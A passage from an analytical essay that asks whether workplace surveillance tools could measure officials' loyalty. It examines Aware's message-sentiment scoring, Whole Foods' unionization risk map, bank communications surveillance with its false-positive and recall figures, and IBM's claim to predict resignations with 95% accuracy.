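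Such monitoring may still be useful to a ruler who only needs officials to be at their desks and process a set number of permits. Software can check both, and the truck drivers show that people will obey a rule when a device makes breaking it hard to hide. But he cannot learn from the monitoring whether officials would carry out an unlawful order.

When everyone acts loyal, the act could even keep a ruler in power if officials judge their chances by watching one another, as soldiers do in Singh's account of coups. If monitoring leads everyone to look busy and willing, each dissenter sees colleagues who seem committed and concludes that resistance is hopeless. But the ruler sees the same behavior and may overestimate his support until he has to rely on it.

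These findings are also a poor guide to what AI can do. Counting active seconds and dividing by 600 requires no AI, and a better model would not change the result. But a person or model that could read the screenshots might notice that Ana was checking a contract and Ben was copying a table. Used this way, the tracker is a form of content monitoring, and its accuracy depends on how well the reader understands what is on the screen. An employer such as HCL, which keeps separate records of output, could test such a system's judgements of work, but would have no comparable record for testing its judgements of loyalty.

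## Scoring the mood of groups: Aware and Whole Foods

A monitoring program can also score a whole team, office or shop instead of one person. That could be enough for a ruler. If he knows which regiment is turning against him, he can give an unpopular order to a different one without knowing what each soldier thinks.

Aware, founded in Ohio in 2017, sells software that estimates the mood of staff from their messages. Whole Foods, an American grocery chain owned by Amazon, reportedly rated its stores by how likely their workers were to unionize. Most of the known factors in that rating had nothing to do with messages.

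### How Aware scores messages

CNBC reported on Aware in February 2024 under a headline that included "thought crime". Fox 11 Los Angeles' *These major companies are using AI to snoop through employees' messages* says Walmart, Delta, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks reportedly use the software on staff chats. It also repeats Aware's claim to have assessed up to 20 billion messages from more than 3 million employees. The OECD's *AI-Powered Employee Surveillance Raises Privacy and Labor Rights Concerns* (2024), an entry in an AI incident database, classes the case as harm that has already happened because employers were using the tools.

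That list does not show how each company uses the software. Aware has sold one tool that tracks mood and another that searches archived messages, and a client might want only the archive, for example to have records ready for a lawsuit.

In a listing on Microsoft's software marketplace, Aware describes the mood tool, Spotlight. Together with the company's other product material, it suggests a process like this:

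1. The software connects to a service such as Microsoft Teams and collects messages, including direct messages and those in private groups.
2. A model labels each message positive, neutral or negative. Other models look for toxic or inappropriate speech.
3. The program combines the labels from a whole group into scores for the sentiment and "health" of its conversations.
4. Managers follow these scores over time, or look up the sentiment around a particular term, such as the name of a new policy.

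The listing gives no formula for the third step. A simple one would subtract the share of negative messages from the share of positive ones. A department that sent 1,000 messages in a week, 250 of them positive and 100 negative, would score +15. If the company then announced job cuts and negative messages rose to 200, the score would drop to +5.

*Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (Alfayez and Binkhonain, 2026) describes several ways to do the second step, which is the hard one. In the traditional method, people label a large set of examples, and a program learns from them how to label new messages. A newer method needs no labeled examples. It converts the message and each possible label into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the label whose numbers are closest to the message's. A developer can also ask a chatbot which label fits.

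Aware's 20 billion messages come to about 6,700 per employee. These figures measure how much text the software has processed, not how often its labels were right, and the marketplace listing doesn't give an error rate.

The security firm Mimecast bought Aware in August 2024. Aware had by then raised $76.9 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In Mimecast's announcement, Aware's chief executive, Jeff Schumann, emphasised the software's ability to find "real-time insider threats at scale", which is a different use from measuring morale.

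Governments can also buy Aware. In January 2026 Mimecast offered it through the UK government's Digital Marketplace, a catalogue of technology for public bodies. The listing's datasheet (Mimecast, 2024) describes a search tool for security, legal and personnel investigations. The tool covers Slack, Teams and Zoom and keeps messages that staff have edited or deleted. The listing does not show that any ministry has bought the product.

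### The Whole Foods map

The news site Business Insider revealed the Whole Foods map in April 2020. Its reporters saw internal documents and spoke to at least five people who knew about the map, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*. The map gave each of the chain's 510 stores a risk score based on more than two dozen measures. According to a note on the map, its purpose was to "identify stores at risk of unionisation" early and direct resources to them.

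The report is probably accurate. In the reply Computer Weekly quotes, Whole Foods did not deny that the map existed. It said that an "overwhelming majority" of its staff preferred a direct relationship with the company to union representation. Later in 2020, Recode obtained an Amazon memo about a different mapping system. The memo listed "Whole Foods Market Activism/Unionization Efforts" as one of the data sets.

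The known inputs fall into three rough groups.

- **The area.** Computer Weekly lists the local unemployment rate, the share of families in poverty and the distance to a union office. The Verge's *Whole Foods is Reportedly Using a Heat Map to Track Stores* (2020) adds the size of local union membership.
- **The store.** These inputs include average pay, total sales, racial diversity and violations recorded by the federal workplace safety agency. *Solidarity and diversity* (2020), a forum post that quotes Business Insider, reports that riskier stores had lower pay, lower diversity and higher sales.
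- **The staff.** The map used staff turnover, employee "loyalty", calls to a personnel tipline and a category called "team member sentiment".

Few of these inputs record anything a worker wrote or said. The map rates the conditions in which workers might organise, and a government could rate its garrisons in a similar way, using data on late pay, desertions and the regions soldiers come from.

### Why a union drive resembles a refusal of orders

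Union organising resembles a coordinated refusal by officials more closely than most things employers try to predict. An employer can easily replace one worker who demands higher pay, but not the staff of a whole store. Each worker is more likely to join if they expect others to, like the soldiers in Singh's account of coups. The first organisers have to sound out colleagues while the employer hopes to find them.

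The resemblance is limited, because a union drive eventually has to become public for the organisers to get the election they need, while people who plan to disobey an order have no reason to announce it. They also risk prison or worse, whereas organisers in the United States have legal protection.

The National Labor Relations Board enforces federal labor law for most private employers. According to its guide *Interfering with employee rights (Section 7 & 8(a)(1))*, a company may not spy on union activity or create the impression that it is spying. The law protects even a single worker trying to start a group action. Employers may poll staff about their support for a union only under strict conditions, including a secret ballot. The law does not cover government employers.

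It is less clear whether the law forbids such a map. Wilma Liebman, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, told Recode that compiling data like Amazon's was unlikely to be illegal in itself. Legal problems could arise once employees knew that the company was watching their organising, which implies a threat. Employers therefore have another reason to keep such a system secret.

The government's position has also shifted. Abruzzo (2022), then general counsel of the NLRB, warned in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* that pervasive electronic surveillance could interfere with workers' rights to organise. Her successor's office rescinded the memo in February 2025, according to the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* page. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported in 2026 that the board, with a third Republican member, was about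 to rethink several union-friendly precedents. The ban on spying is statutory and does not depend on the memo, but the board could become more tolerant of software that comes close to spying.

### Testing the map against union elections

An advantage of the map is that its accuracy can eventually be checked against the labour board's public records of union election requests and results. A researcher with the store scores from a fixed date could wait two years, note which stores' workers had requested an election, and calculate the AUC. Requests would be a better measure than union victories, since organisers can be active in a store and still lose.

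The accounts of the map describe its inputs and purpose but not how often high-risk stores went on to organise. Whole Foods could check this far more easily than an outsider because it has the scores. An outsider could rebuild part of the map from public figures on unemployment, poverty and safety violations, but would then be testing a copy that lacks the company's own data on staff.

Even with the scores, three problems would remain. One is the small number of cases. Workers at a Whole Foods store in Philadelphia voted to unionize in January 2025. If that were the only one of the 510 stores to do so, the AUC would be the share of the other 509 that the map ranked below it. A random ranking would have a 10% chance of putting that store among the 51 riskiest, so a good result would prove very little.

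Another problem is that the company acts on the scores. If it raises pay at a high-risk store and the workers then lose interest in a union, a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

Even the public record of a union vote can remain in dispute for a long time. Perez-Castells and Sholtis (2026), in *Whole Foods workers picketed outside a Logan Square store*, reported that the Philadelphia workers were still waiting to begin bargaining 22 months after their vote. Whole Foods had contested the election, and for part of that time the labour board did not have enough members to rule. A researcher would have to decide in advance whether to count a disputed vote.

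### How well software judges tone at work

A mood score like Aware's is harder to check because nobody keeps a public record of how staff felt. Researchers instead ask people to label messages and then compare the software's labels with theirs. Private workplace chats are rarely available for this, so the closest substitute is comments that software developers post about their work.

Saifullah, Azmain and Hye (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, on comments from GitHub, where developers share code; Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's questions; and Jira, where teams track tasks and faults. They tested the model before and after training it on similar comments.

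| Source of comments | Accuracy, no extra training | Negative comments found, no extra training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 67% | 93% |
| Stack Overflow | 85% | 68% | 13% |
| Jira | 67% | 54% | 98% |

About 79% of the Stack Overflow comments were neutral, so a program that labelled every comment neutral would have scored nearly as well as the model, which got 85%. The Jira result somewhat understates the model's ability. The Jira set has no neutral comments, so every neutral label counted as an error, and the researchers' figures imply that the model labelled most of the negative comments it missed as neutral.

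Training on similar text fixed most of the errors on GitHub and Jira, but on Stack Overflow it made the model call almost everything negative. BERT, an older model, reached 90% on Stack Overflow after training on the same kind of comments. A vendor that adapts its software to a client's messages could therefore make it much better or much worse, and would have to test it on new messages to find out which.

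Jargon is one reason for the errors. Alfayez and Binkhonain report that general sentiment tools often do poorly on developers' language, and that a tool built for one setting tends to do worse in another. They found that models with no special training made mistakes mainly because people disagree about the right label and because some statements are what they call polar facts, which report good or bad news without expressing a feeling. For example, "The payment page is down again" may be a calm description of a fault. A team that repairs faults will write such things all day, and the software could rate it as unhappy even if it is content.

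The chatbot test used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old in 2026. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes with jargon, but it cannot settle a disagreement between two people about how a third person felt.

Good models can now recognise sarcasm, which used to be the standard example of what software cannot understand. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders? (2026)* tested dozens of models on posts that included a set of difficult sarcastic ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all of the sarcastic posts and GPT-5 Mini recognised 99%, but GPT-4o-mini found only about 26%, and GPT-5 Nano, one of the cheapest, found 5%.

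Price does not fully explain the difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite also found every sarcastic post and cost $1.18 per 50,000 posts, about half as much as GPT-4o-mini. At that price, a company could label the 20 billion messages that Aware claims for roughly $470,000, if they were about as long as the test posts. A client who doesn't know which model a vendor uses cannot tell whether the model detects sarcasm almost perfectly or hardly at all.

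The posts were not workplace chats, though, where a joke may depend on something that happened in a meeting. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, describes a study of the nuclear industry in which models specialised in the topic struggled with sarcasm more than general ones did. It also cites evidence that models do worse, especially on sarcasm, with the English of countries such as India than with that of countries where most people speak it natively.

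Dialect is a more serious problem, because the errors affect some groups more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2019 study in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. A second study that year trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all of them. The bias came partly from the human labels, since people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect.

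Those programs are old, but newer technology still has the problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. On average, these models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on texts in African American English. Scoring answers is a different task from finding toxic messages, so the size of the gap in a product like Aware is uncertain.

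### From the group to the individual

A system like this needs no new capability to score individuals, because it labels each message before it computes any average, and each message has an author. Mimecast's datasheet lists filters for negative sentiment and for a particular user in the same search tool. Customers can restrict who sees what, but they set those restrictions themselves. If an employer promises to look only at groups, it is promising to limit how it uses the software, and staff would have trouble checking that it does.

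However, the accuracy does not carry over. Suppose that 10% of a department's messages are negative in a normal week and 20% in a bad one. The software finds 70% of the negative messages and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Flagged in a normal week | Flagged in a bad week |
|---|---|---|
| Department, 10,000 messages | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| One person, 10 messages | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The change is unmistakable for the department. The software overstates the number of negative messages in both weeks, but if its errors are independent, chance would rarely move either total by more than about 80. For one person, the difference is less than one message. One week's count of flagged messages would identify unhappy employees with an AUC of only about 0.63.

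An employer can reduce this problem by waiting for more messages to accumulate. Over the 6,700 messages that Aware has processed for the average employee, chance errors would mostly cancel out for individuals as well. But errors tied to how a person writes or what their job involves would remain, so someone who speaks a dialect the model misreads, jokes constantly or reports faults for a living will look negative year after year. These errors matter a great deal when a manager compares two employees, or two departments that do different work, but less when the manager compares a department with itself a month earlier, because most of the same people are still in it.

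Even a correct label would describe only the tone of a message. Someone who complains loudly about a new policy may not intend to resist it, and an organiser who suspects the company reads the chats can be cheerful there and make plans elsewhere.

The Whole Foods map is even less able to identify individuals. Everyone in a store works at the same distance from the union office and in the same local economy, so those inputs cannot distinguish one cashier from another. In May 2020 five US senators wrote to ask the company whether it also tracked individual workers who might be organising (Office of Senator Schatz, 2020). The average store had about 186 employees. If the map correctly identified a store that size where five employees were organising, a manager who picked one employee at random would be right less than 3% of the time. To find the five, the company would need other information,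 such as their messages.

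## Surveillance of bank employees' messages

Large banks already search their employees' messages every day. Regulators require them to record what staff write and to look for signs of market abuse, mainly insider trading (trading on information the public doesn't have) and price manipulation. Few other employers search so many messages to find a few people who have good reason to hide what they are doing.

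### Why banks must keep and review messages

Messages can show why someone made a trade, whereas trading records show only what they bought and when. *Communications Surveillance Is Catching Up* (2026), an article from NICE Actimize, which sells surveillance software to banks, describes messages as a possible "smoking gun" that turns a suspicious trade into a case for the regulator.

In the United Kingdom, the duty comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. According to the FCA's *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025), firms must record and monitor calls and messages about regulated business, such as arranging deals, and the conversations that lead up to it. They must also take reasonable steps to stop staff from using unrecorded channels. The rules do not cover messages about the time and place of a meeting.

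A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule gives American brokers a broad duty to keep business messages, and investment advisers have a narrower duty, according to *SEC Penalties for Off Channel Communications*, a guide by the law firm Carlton Fields. A regulator can fine a firm for failing to keep messages even if nobody wrote anything improper. Banks therefore have a reason to pay for surveillance whether or not it catches anyone.

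### From a message to an investigation

Saifr's *Survey*, an article from another vendor of compliance software, gives the phrase "stealing bases" as an example of a false alert. A trader might use the phrase in a message to a colleague about a baseball player.

The bank's software first copies the message into an archive, along with everything else staff send by email, on Microsoft Teams or through the Bloomberg terminals that traders use. Each press of the Enter key creates a separate record, so one short chat can produce hundreds. The software transcribes phone calls before searching them.

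The traditional way to detect suspicious messages is a lexicon, a list of words and phrases. If "stealing" is on the list, the message produces an alert. Newer programs look at the words around the match, or use a language model to judge what the conversation is about, and would probably recognise that the message is about baseball. Many banks run both kinds because people "can't yet get comfortable with one or the other", one head of surveillance said in *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026) from 1LoD, which runs a network for people in that job.

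An analyst then opens the alert, reads the surrounding messages and closes it. Banks send much of this first review to cheaper offshore centres, where about a third of the staff who monitor written messages work. If the trader had been writing about a client's confidential order instead, the analyst would have passed the alert to a specialist, who could compare the message with the trades. The compliance department usually makes the final decision on whether to report the case to the regulator.

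### One large bank's daily alerts

The research firm A-Team Group interviewed senior staff at 16 banks, brokers, asset managers and hedge funds about how they monitor employees' messages. Saifr, which benefits if older systems look bad, commissioned the survey. *New White Paper*, a summary on the firm's news site A-Team Insight, reports that one of the largest institutions scans about 5.5 million messages a day and that 0.1% of them produce an alert. Interviewees at all types of firm said that more than 90% of their alerts were wrong, and some said as many as 99% were.

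At an alert rate of 0.1%, the institution has 5,500 alerts to review each day. If 95% are false positives, 275 merit follow-up. Saifr reports 7,000 alerts, so the 0.1% seems to be rounded down.

| Share of alerts that are wrong | Alerts that merit follow-up, out of 5,500 | Out of 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 550 | 700 |
| 95% | 275 | 350 |
| 99% | 55 | 70 |

In the survey, "false-positive rate" means the share in the first column. Only about 0.1% of all harmless messages triggered false alerts, or 5,225 out of almost 5.5 million. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 55,000 false alerts a day.

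Even at a rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 100 messages a day, or about 25,000 in a working year, would trigger roughly 24 false alerts in that time. A busy employee with no alerts would be unusual, so a single alert is very weak evidence about the person who caused it.

The 275 are messages that a reviewer thought worth a second look, and many will turn out to have an innocent explanation.

The survey's best-known finding is that reviewers spend 40% to 60% of their time on alerts that turn out to be non-issues, but published descriptions of it differ. A-Team Insight applies the figure to reviewers and managers in general, while Saifr's *Electronic Communications Monitoring*, the sponsor's page for the report, applies it to "some analysts". A-Team Insight's *Electronic Communications Monitoring*, the research firm's page for the same report, also includes administrative tasks in the total.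 The safest reading is that false alerts take up a large part of many reviewers' time.

These results mostly reflect old technology. Many of the firms use systems that are at least five to ten years old and depend on fixed lexicons. The cost of language models no longer explains this. At the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in the sarcasm tests described earlier, labelling all 5.5 million messages would cost about $130 a day if they were as long as the test posts. Including the conversation around each message would cost several times more, which a large bank could still easily afford.

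### Fewer alerts and missed cases

One firm in the A-Team survey tuned a language model and cut its alerts by 98%, from about 900,000 to 16,000. Saifr suggests that a 30% to 40% reduction in false alerts is more typical.

The larger cut, from 900,000 alerts to 16,000, may have removed only false alerts, or it may have discarded many that merited follow-up. If 95% of the original alerts were wrong, 45,000 were right, so the firm would have lost at least 29,000 valid alerts. If 99% were wrong, only 9,000 were right, and the new system could have kept them all. Saifr calls the alerts "white-noise", so the firm may have removed only a category that it already considered worthless. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require the number of real cases the firm found before and after the change.

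None of these figures include recall, the share of real cases that the surveillance catches. Reviewers read only the messages that produce alerts, so they can't count the real cases among the millions of others. If the large institution finds 275 real cases a day, it could be catching 90% of about 306 or 10% of 2,750, and its daily alerts would look the same either way.

A bank could estimate recall by having people read a random sample of messages that produced no alert. But if the system missed 275 cases a day, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 of these messages for each case they found. A language model could do the reading, but the bank would then need to know how many cases the model misses. The bank could also plant fake incriminating messages and count how many produce an alert, though this would test only the kinds of misconduct the testers had thought of.

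Reducing false alerts can lower or raise recall. Rohit Jain, an engineer at the vendor Theta Lake, says in RegTech Analyst's *The truth about AI false positive reduction* that a stricter program may miss more genuine misconduct, but that reviewers who see hundreds of false alerts get tired and start to dismiss real ones. What matters is recall across the whole process, where moderate losses at each stage can add up to more than half of the true cases. In a hypothetical example, if a bank captures 90% of the relevant messages, its software flags 60% of the true cases among them and its reviewers recognise 80% of those, the bank finds about 43% of the total.

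Vendors sometimes suggest that older systems have poor recall. A-Team Insight reported that NICE, the parent company of NICE Actimize, had introduced a language-model product that it expected to cut false positives by up to 85% and find up to four times more misconduct than conventional methods. If a bank found four times as many cases after switching, its old system had been catching at most a quarter of them. The figures are a sales projection, not a test result, but if they are right, banks have relied for years on systems that may miss most of the misconduct they look for.

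The banks are more optimistic. In the 1LoD survey, 93% were confident or very confident that their surveillance could detect future market abuse. But 22% said they lacked the budget to manage the risk of market abuse effectively, so some firms must have given both answers. Most of the survey's percentages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that about 27 firms answered and that one firm's answer can change a result by almost four percentage points.

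One head of trade surveillance told 1LoD that the industry was still trying to cut false positives from 99% of alerts to 95%, and questioned the value of doing so. Reviewers would read 20 alerts for each real case instead of 100, but the bank would not catch any more people if the number of real cases among the alerts stayed the same.

### AI agents as first reviewers

First review accounts for most of the cost of surveillance. One global bank estimated for 1LoD that an institution like itself might produce 650,000 alerts a year from written messages. Yet 80% of the firms surveyed have 20 or fewer full-time staff reviewing such alerts. If 20 people shared those alerts over 250 working days, each would handle 130 a day, or about one every four minutes. 1LoD concludes that banks must rely heavily on filters and sampling to reduce the load.

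Some banks have begun to hand the review of alerts to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. An agent can collect the messages and other records related to an alert, write an account of what happened and check its own analysis for errors. Vendors sell services in which agents replace the first level of human reviewers, and 1LoD reports that banks, mostly mid-sized ones, are adopting these services.

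Adoption is at an early stage. In the 1LoD survey, 8% of firms had fully built AI into their surveillance of written messages, and 70% were testing or deploying it. No firm had fully built it into surveillance of trades, where language models are less obviously useful.

A survey of 43 institutions that NICE Actimize and the consultancy Capco carried out between March and May 2025 seems to show faster progress. More than 80% of the largest banks surveyed were upgrading to AI-driven platforms, according to NICE Actimize's *Communications Surveillance Benchmarking Report Key Takeaways*, an advertisement for a webinar. But an upgrade can take years, and the figure covers only the largest banks. Capco's introduction to the survey, *Communications Surveillance Benchmarking Report* (Parry, Lappage and Jellil, 2025), lists AI-generated alerts, sentiment analysis and better transcription among the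 uses that banks have adopted or are exploring.

The main obstacles to using agents seem to be inside the banks. Teams that check their bank's statistical models find it hard to approve a program that may give a different answer each time. The head of trade surveillance at a large US investment bank told 1LoD that the bank would "absolutely never" let an outside service sort its alerts, because it would lose control of a core process.

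1LoD considers this caution excessive, arguing that a human check on every decision only moves the bottleneck. Richard Littlechild, an FCA official who wrote the report's foreword, welcomes AI but describes technology as "an enhancer, not a replacement" for human judgement. The disagreement is partly about errors that nobody would notice. If an agent closes 95% of alerts and nobody reviews them, its mistakes will go unseen, just like the messages that never produced an alert. A bank can limit this risk by having people check a sample of the closed alerts. This is much easier than measuring the recall of the original search, because real cases are far more common among alerts than among messages in general.

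AI agents could reduce a ruler's reliance on human watchers, but banks have not yet reduced theirs on a large scale. In the 1LoD survey, 26% of firms expected to have fewer surveillance staff over the following 12 months, 26% expected more and 48% expected no change. Almost all the firms that expected cuts were global institutions that had already invested heavily in technology.

Capco's *Surveillance Newsletter* (2026) recommends a different use of AI, as an assistant to human analysts. It suggests, for example, "enhanced surveillance" of people who have broken several rules or are already under investigation. The analyst gives a model the bank's written policies and examples of violations, and the model searches many more of that person's messages than the standard system would flag.

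A program's alerts are more likely to be right when it searches the messages of someone already under suspicion. Suppose that 5% of its alerts are right when it searches everyone, and that a suspect's messages are ten times as likely to contain a real case. If the program's error rates stay the same, about 35% of its alerts on the suspect will be right. A security service that already distrusts a particular official could therefore find the same software far more useful than one that searches a whole ministry for unknown dissenters.

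### Obstacles in the data

When 1LoD asked firms which data problem most limited their systems, 24% chose records scattered across separate systems, 24% a lack of standard formats or identifiers, and 23% inconsistent or poor-quality data. Together these make up 71% of the answers, and a better language model would not solve most of these problems.

One difficulty is identifying who sent each message or made each call. A trader may appear under one name in email, another in a chat program and only as a phone line in a call recording. A surveillance chief at a US bank told 1LoD that assigning calls and messages to the right person every time remains a challenge. A bank that misidentifies someone may investigate an innocent person or fail to connect two parts of the same conversation.

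Language causes other gaps. One bank's Hindi system failed on messages that staff had typed on English keyboards, so the bank had to build a separate model for them. People also switch languages mid-conversation. The share of firms that covered five languages or fewer fell from 46% in 2024 to 26% in 2026. Banks credit AI translation and transcription for much of this progress, but the software still fails when phone lines are noisy or traders shout over one another. The FCA mentions one transcription service that was "largely inaccurate".

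A good detection program can still perform badly if it receives incomplete or mislabelled material. Regulators sometimes punish banks for such failures. According to Capco, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, fined a large European bank $5 million in September 2025 because its trade surveillance had gaps in its stored data and produced too many false alerts.

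### From market abuse to workplace culture

Banks have also started to use the same software to look for signs of a bad workplace culture. In 2024, 59% of firms told 1LoD that they did this. In 2026, 89% said so, although 1LoD's commentary describes some of this use as planned. The question covered only deliberate searches, not signs that reviewers came across while looking for market abuse.

1LoD gives several reasons for the change. In December 2025 the FCA published a policy that treats bullying and harassment as relevant to whether someone is fit to work in finance. Language models can detect an aggressive tone where a lexicon would need a list of insults. Heads of surveillance must also compete with other projects for money, and a system that warns of many kinds of trouble is easier to justify than one that looks only for market abuse.

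A bank can change what it searches employees' messages for without making new recordings, and with a language model it may need only new instructions. A government that began by searching officials' messages for corruption could later search them for dissent in the same way.

Banks are much more reluctant to rate individuals. In the 1LoD survey, 93% said they did not analyse traders' behaviour to filter alerts, up from 86% in 2024. Most heads of surveillance thought such profiling was unethical or would violate privacy law. Others doubted that it worked. One said regulators and auditors were pushing the bank to do it, but that it "hasn't really yielded any results".

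One bank takes a different view and uses a system that combines trading, messages, personnel records and earlier incidents on the same desk into a risk score for each person. Its head of surveillance said that the scores help to rank alerts and have revealed abuse that the bank had not detected before. This is the nearest equivalent in banking to a loyalty score for officials. The only evidence that the scores work is this manager's account, with no error rate and no comparison with a simpler method. A score that includes earlier incidents can also reinforce itself, because a person under closer scrutiny is more likely to have a minor breach on record, which raises the score again.

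### Off-channel messaging

The easiest way to avoid all this software is to use an app that the bank doesn't record. Regulators call this off-channel messaging, and it became a major issue in December 2021, when JPMorgan paid $200 million for failing to monitor its employees' use of WhatsApp and iMessage. In 2022, 16 Wall Street firms paid a total of $1.1 billion, and Barclays, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and UBS paid $125 million each, Finance Magnates reported. The SEC and the CFTC jointly brought these cases.

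In another round of fines in January 2025, the SEC fined nine investment advisers and three brokers more than $63 million, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines*. In an April 2026 announcement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC reported 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year, which began in October 2021. That total excludes the CFTC's fines. Carlton Fields gives a total of about $2.7 billion from some 60 firms, perhaps because it counted penalties from both regulators.

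The SEC's new leadership criticised the campaign in the same announcement, arguing that the cases had shown no direct harm to investors. Banks also want looser rules. In October 2025 their trade association, SIFMA, urged the SEC to limit the duty to keep messages to those that deal with clients and substantively concern investments or securities, according to ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (2025). The CFTC was still bringing cases in September 2025, but it fined three banks only $500,000 each.

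The fines are therefore a poor measure of how many people avoid monitored channels. They rose when regulators looked for the practice and fell when regulators lost interest, and the amounts depend on the firm's size and how well it cooperates. They do show that staff at many of the world's largest banks did business on unrecorded apps despite rules against it. Not all of them were hiding something. ThinkAdvisor notes that some brokers do it for convenience, and a client who prefers WhatsApp gives a salesperson a good reason to use it.

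The FCA collected more direct evidence in its 2025 review of 11 banks. Over 12 months, eight of the banks recorded a total of 178 breaches of their own policies on off-channel messaging, and the other three recorded none. Three of the eight accounted for 131 breaches. People at director level or above were involved in 41% of the breaches, so the practice is not confined to junior staff who don't know the rules.

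These numbers are also limited because the FCA relied on what the banks reported and did not examine anyone's personal phone. It warns that a high number may mean a bank is good at detecting breaches, and that a low number doesn't show that its controls work. The three banks that reported no breaches may have had the most obedient staff or the least effective detection.

Banks have responded partly with bans. Interviewees in the A-Team survey said their firms forbid staff to use Signal, Telegram and personal WhatsApp accounts for work because these remain hard to monitor. Most banks in the FCA's review gave client-facing staff a work phone, sometimes in a bright colour that is easy to spot on a trading floor. Banks have also added channels to their surveillance. In the 1LoD survey, 22% of firms monitored more than 30 channels, up from 14% in 2024, and two-thirds now consider surveillance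 across several channels a minor challenge. But one large US bank found about 70 more channels that it might need to monitor or restrict.

Staff can sometimes evade the software without leaving an approved channel. Most firms in the A-Team survey record only the audio of video meetings. NICE Actimize points out that an audio recording would miss a handwritten note held up to the camera.

Some banks' lexicons include phrases that suggest "channel hopping", a move from a recorded channel to an unrecorded one. Channel hopping is hard to detect even with a good language model. Saifr gives "Let me call you on the phone" as an example of a harmless phrase that AI should learn to ignore, but a trader who wanted to avoid being recorded might write the same thing. To tell the difference, the bank would need to know what was said on the call, and it may not have a recording.

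Two banks in the FCA's review also compare each person's use of the approved apps with their colleagues', and treat unexpectedly low use as a possible sign of off-channel messaging. A government could apply the same test to an official who suddenly stops writing to colleagues. The test would also flag people who prefer to talk in person, and a conspirator could defeat it by continuing to send routine messages.

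## Predicting resignations: IBM's 95 percent claim

Most banks refuse to score individual traders, but some employers give individual employees a flight-risk score, which is an estimate of how likely they are to resign within a set period. The best-known claim about these scores comes from IBM.

In April 2019 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told CNBC that the company could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were likely to leave in the next six months. IBM then had 350,000 employees, and it used the tool on its own staff and sold it to clients, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). The company also claimed better retention had saved it more than $300 million, but it remained "largely silent" about how the technology worked, BenefitsPRO (2019) reported.

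Diane Gherson, IBM's head of human resources, said the program considered thousands of factors, including how long people had been in their jobs, recent promotions, and how their pay compared with that of others inside and outside the company.

### What 95% accuracy could mean

If 5% of staff leave within six months, a program that predicts nobody will leave is 95% accurate, because accuracy also counts the correct predictions about people who stay.

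Much better programs could have the same accuracy. Suppose that 17,500 of IBM's 350,000 employees, or 5%, were going to leave.

| | Names nobody | Names 17,500 people | Names 31,500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers it names | 0 | 8,750 | 15,750 |
| Stayers it names by mistake | 0 | 8,750 | 15,750 |
| Leavers it misses | 17,500 | 8,750 | 1,750 |
| Recall | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |

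The program in the last column would be very useful to a personnel department and the one in the first would be worthless, yet their accuracy is the same. Half of the last program's alerts are wrong, so for each leaver it finds, it makes one fewer miss and one more false alert, and the total number of errors does not change.

The 95% figure would be more impressive if more people were leaving. If 10% of staff left within six months, a program with 95% accuracy would have to identify at least half of them, and at least two-thirds of the people it flagged would in fact leave. Nobody can tell how good the program was without knowing what share of staff left.

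Rometty was speaking in an interview and may have used "accuracy" loosely. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s ‘predictive attrition program’ can identify employees about to quit* describes the tool as roughly 95% accurate "at identifying employees who are about to quit", which sounds more like recall or precision. If IBM meant recall, the tool flagged 95% of the people who left, but flagging 95% of the workforce at random would do about as well. If it meant precision, nearly everyone the tool flagged went on to leave. That would be remarkable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that IBM persuaded many of them to stay, unless the company tested the tool on old records. IBM may also have meant an AUC of 0.95.

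Checking the 95 percent claim would have required IBM to publish how many employees the tool flagged and how many it didn't, with each group split into those who left and those who stayed. IBM would also have had to say whether it tested the tool on a later period than the one used to train it, and whether managers had already acted on the alerts. A comparison with a simple rule, such as flagging everyone who had gone three years without a promotion, would have shown how much the AI added.

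Brian Kropp of the research firm Gartner, whose clients included IBM, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the accuracy of such systems was "still somewhat unknown", though he thought they were better than a manager's guess. His colleague Helen Poitevin was sceptical of vendors who claimed 90% or more. She told SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, that 70% or 80% was generally the figure to look for. But without the share of staff who leave, her figures are as uninformative as Rometty's.

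### How to build a flight-risk model

*A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (2023) defines the task as estimating P(Y = 1 | H), the probability that an employee leaves (Y = 1) given the employee's record over some earlier period (H).

1. Choose the event and the time window, for example a voluntary resignation within the next six months. Dismissals have different causes, so the developer usually leaves them out.
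2. Collect the inputs. SHRM's *How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks* recommends age, gender, marital status, education, time in the job, performance reviews, staff surveys, workload, absences, use of holidays and pay. Each record should contain only what the employer knew on the date of the prediction.
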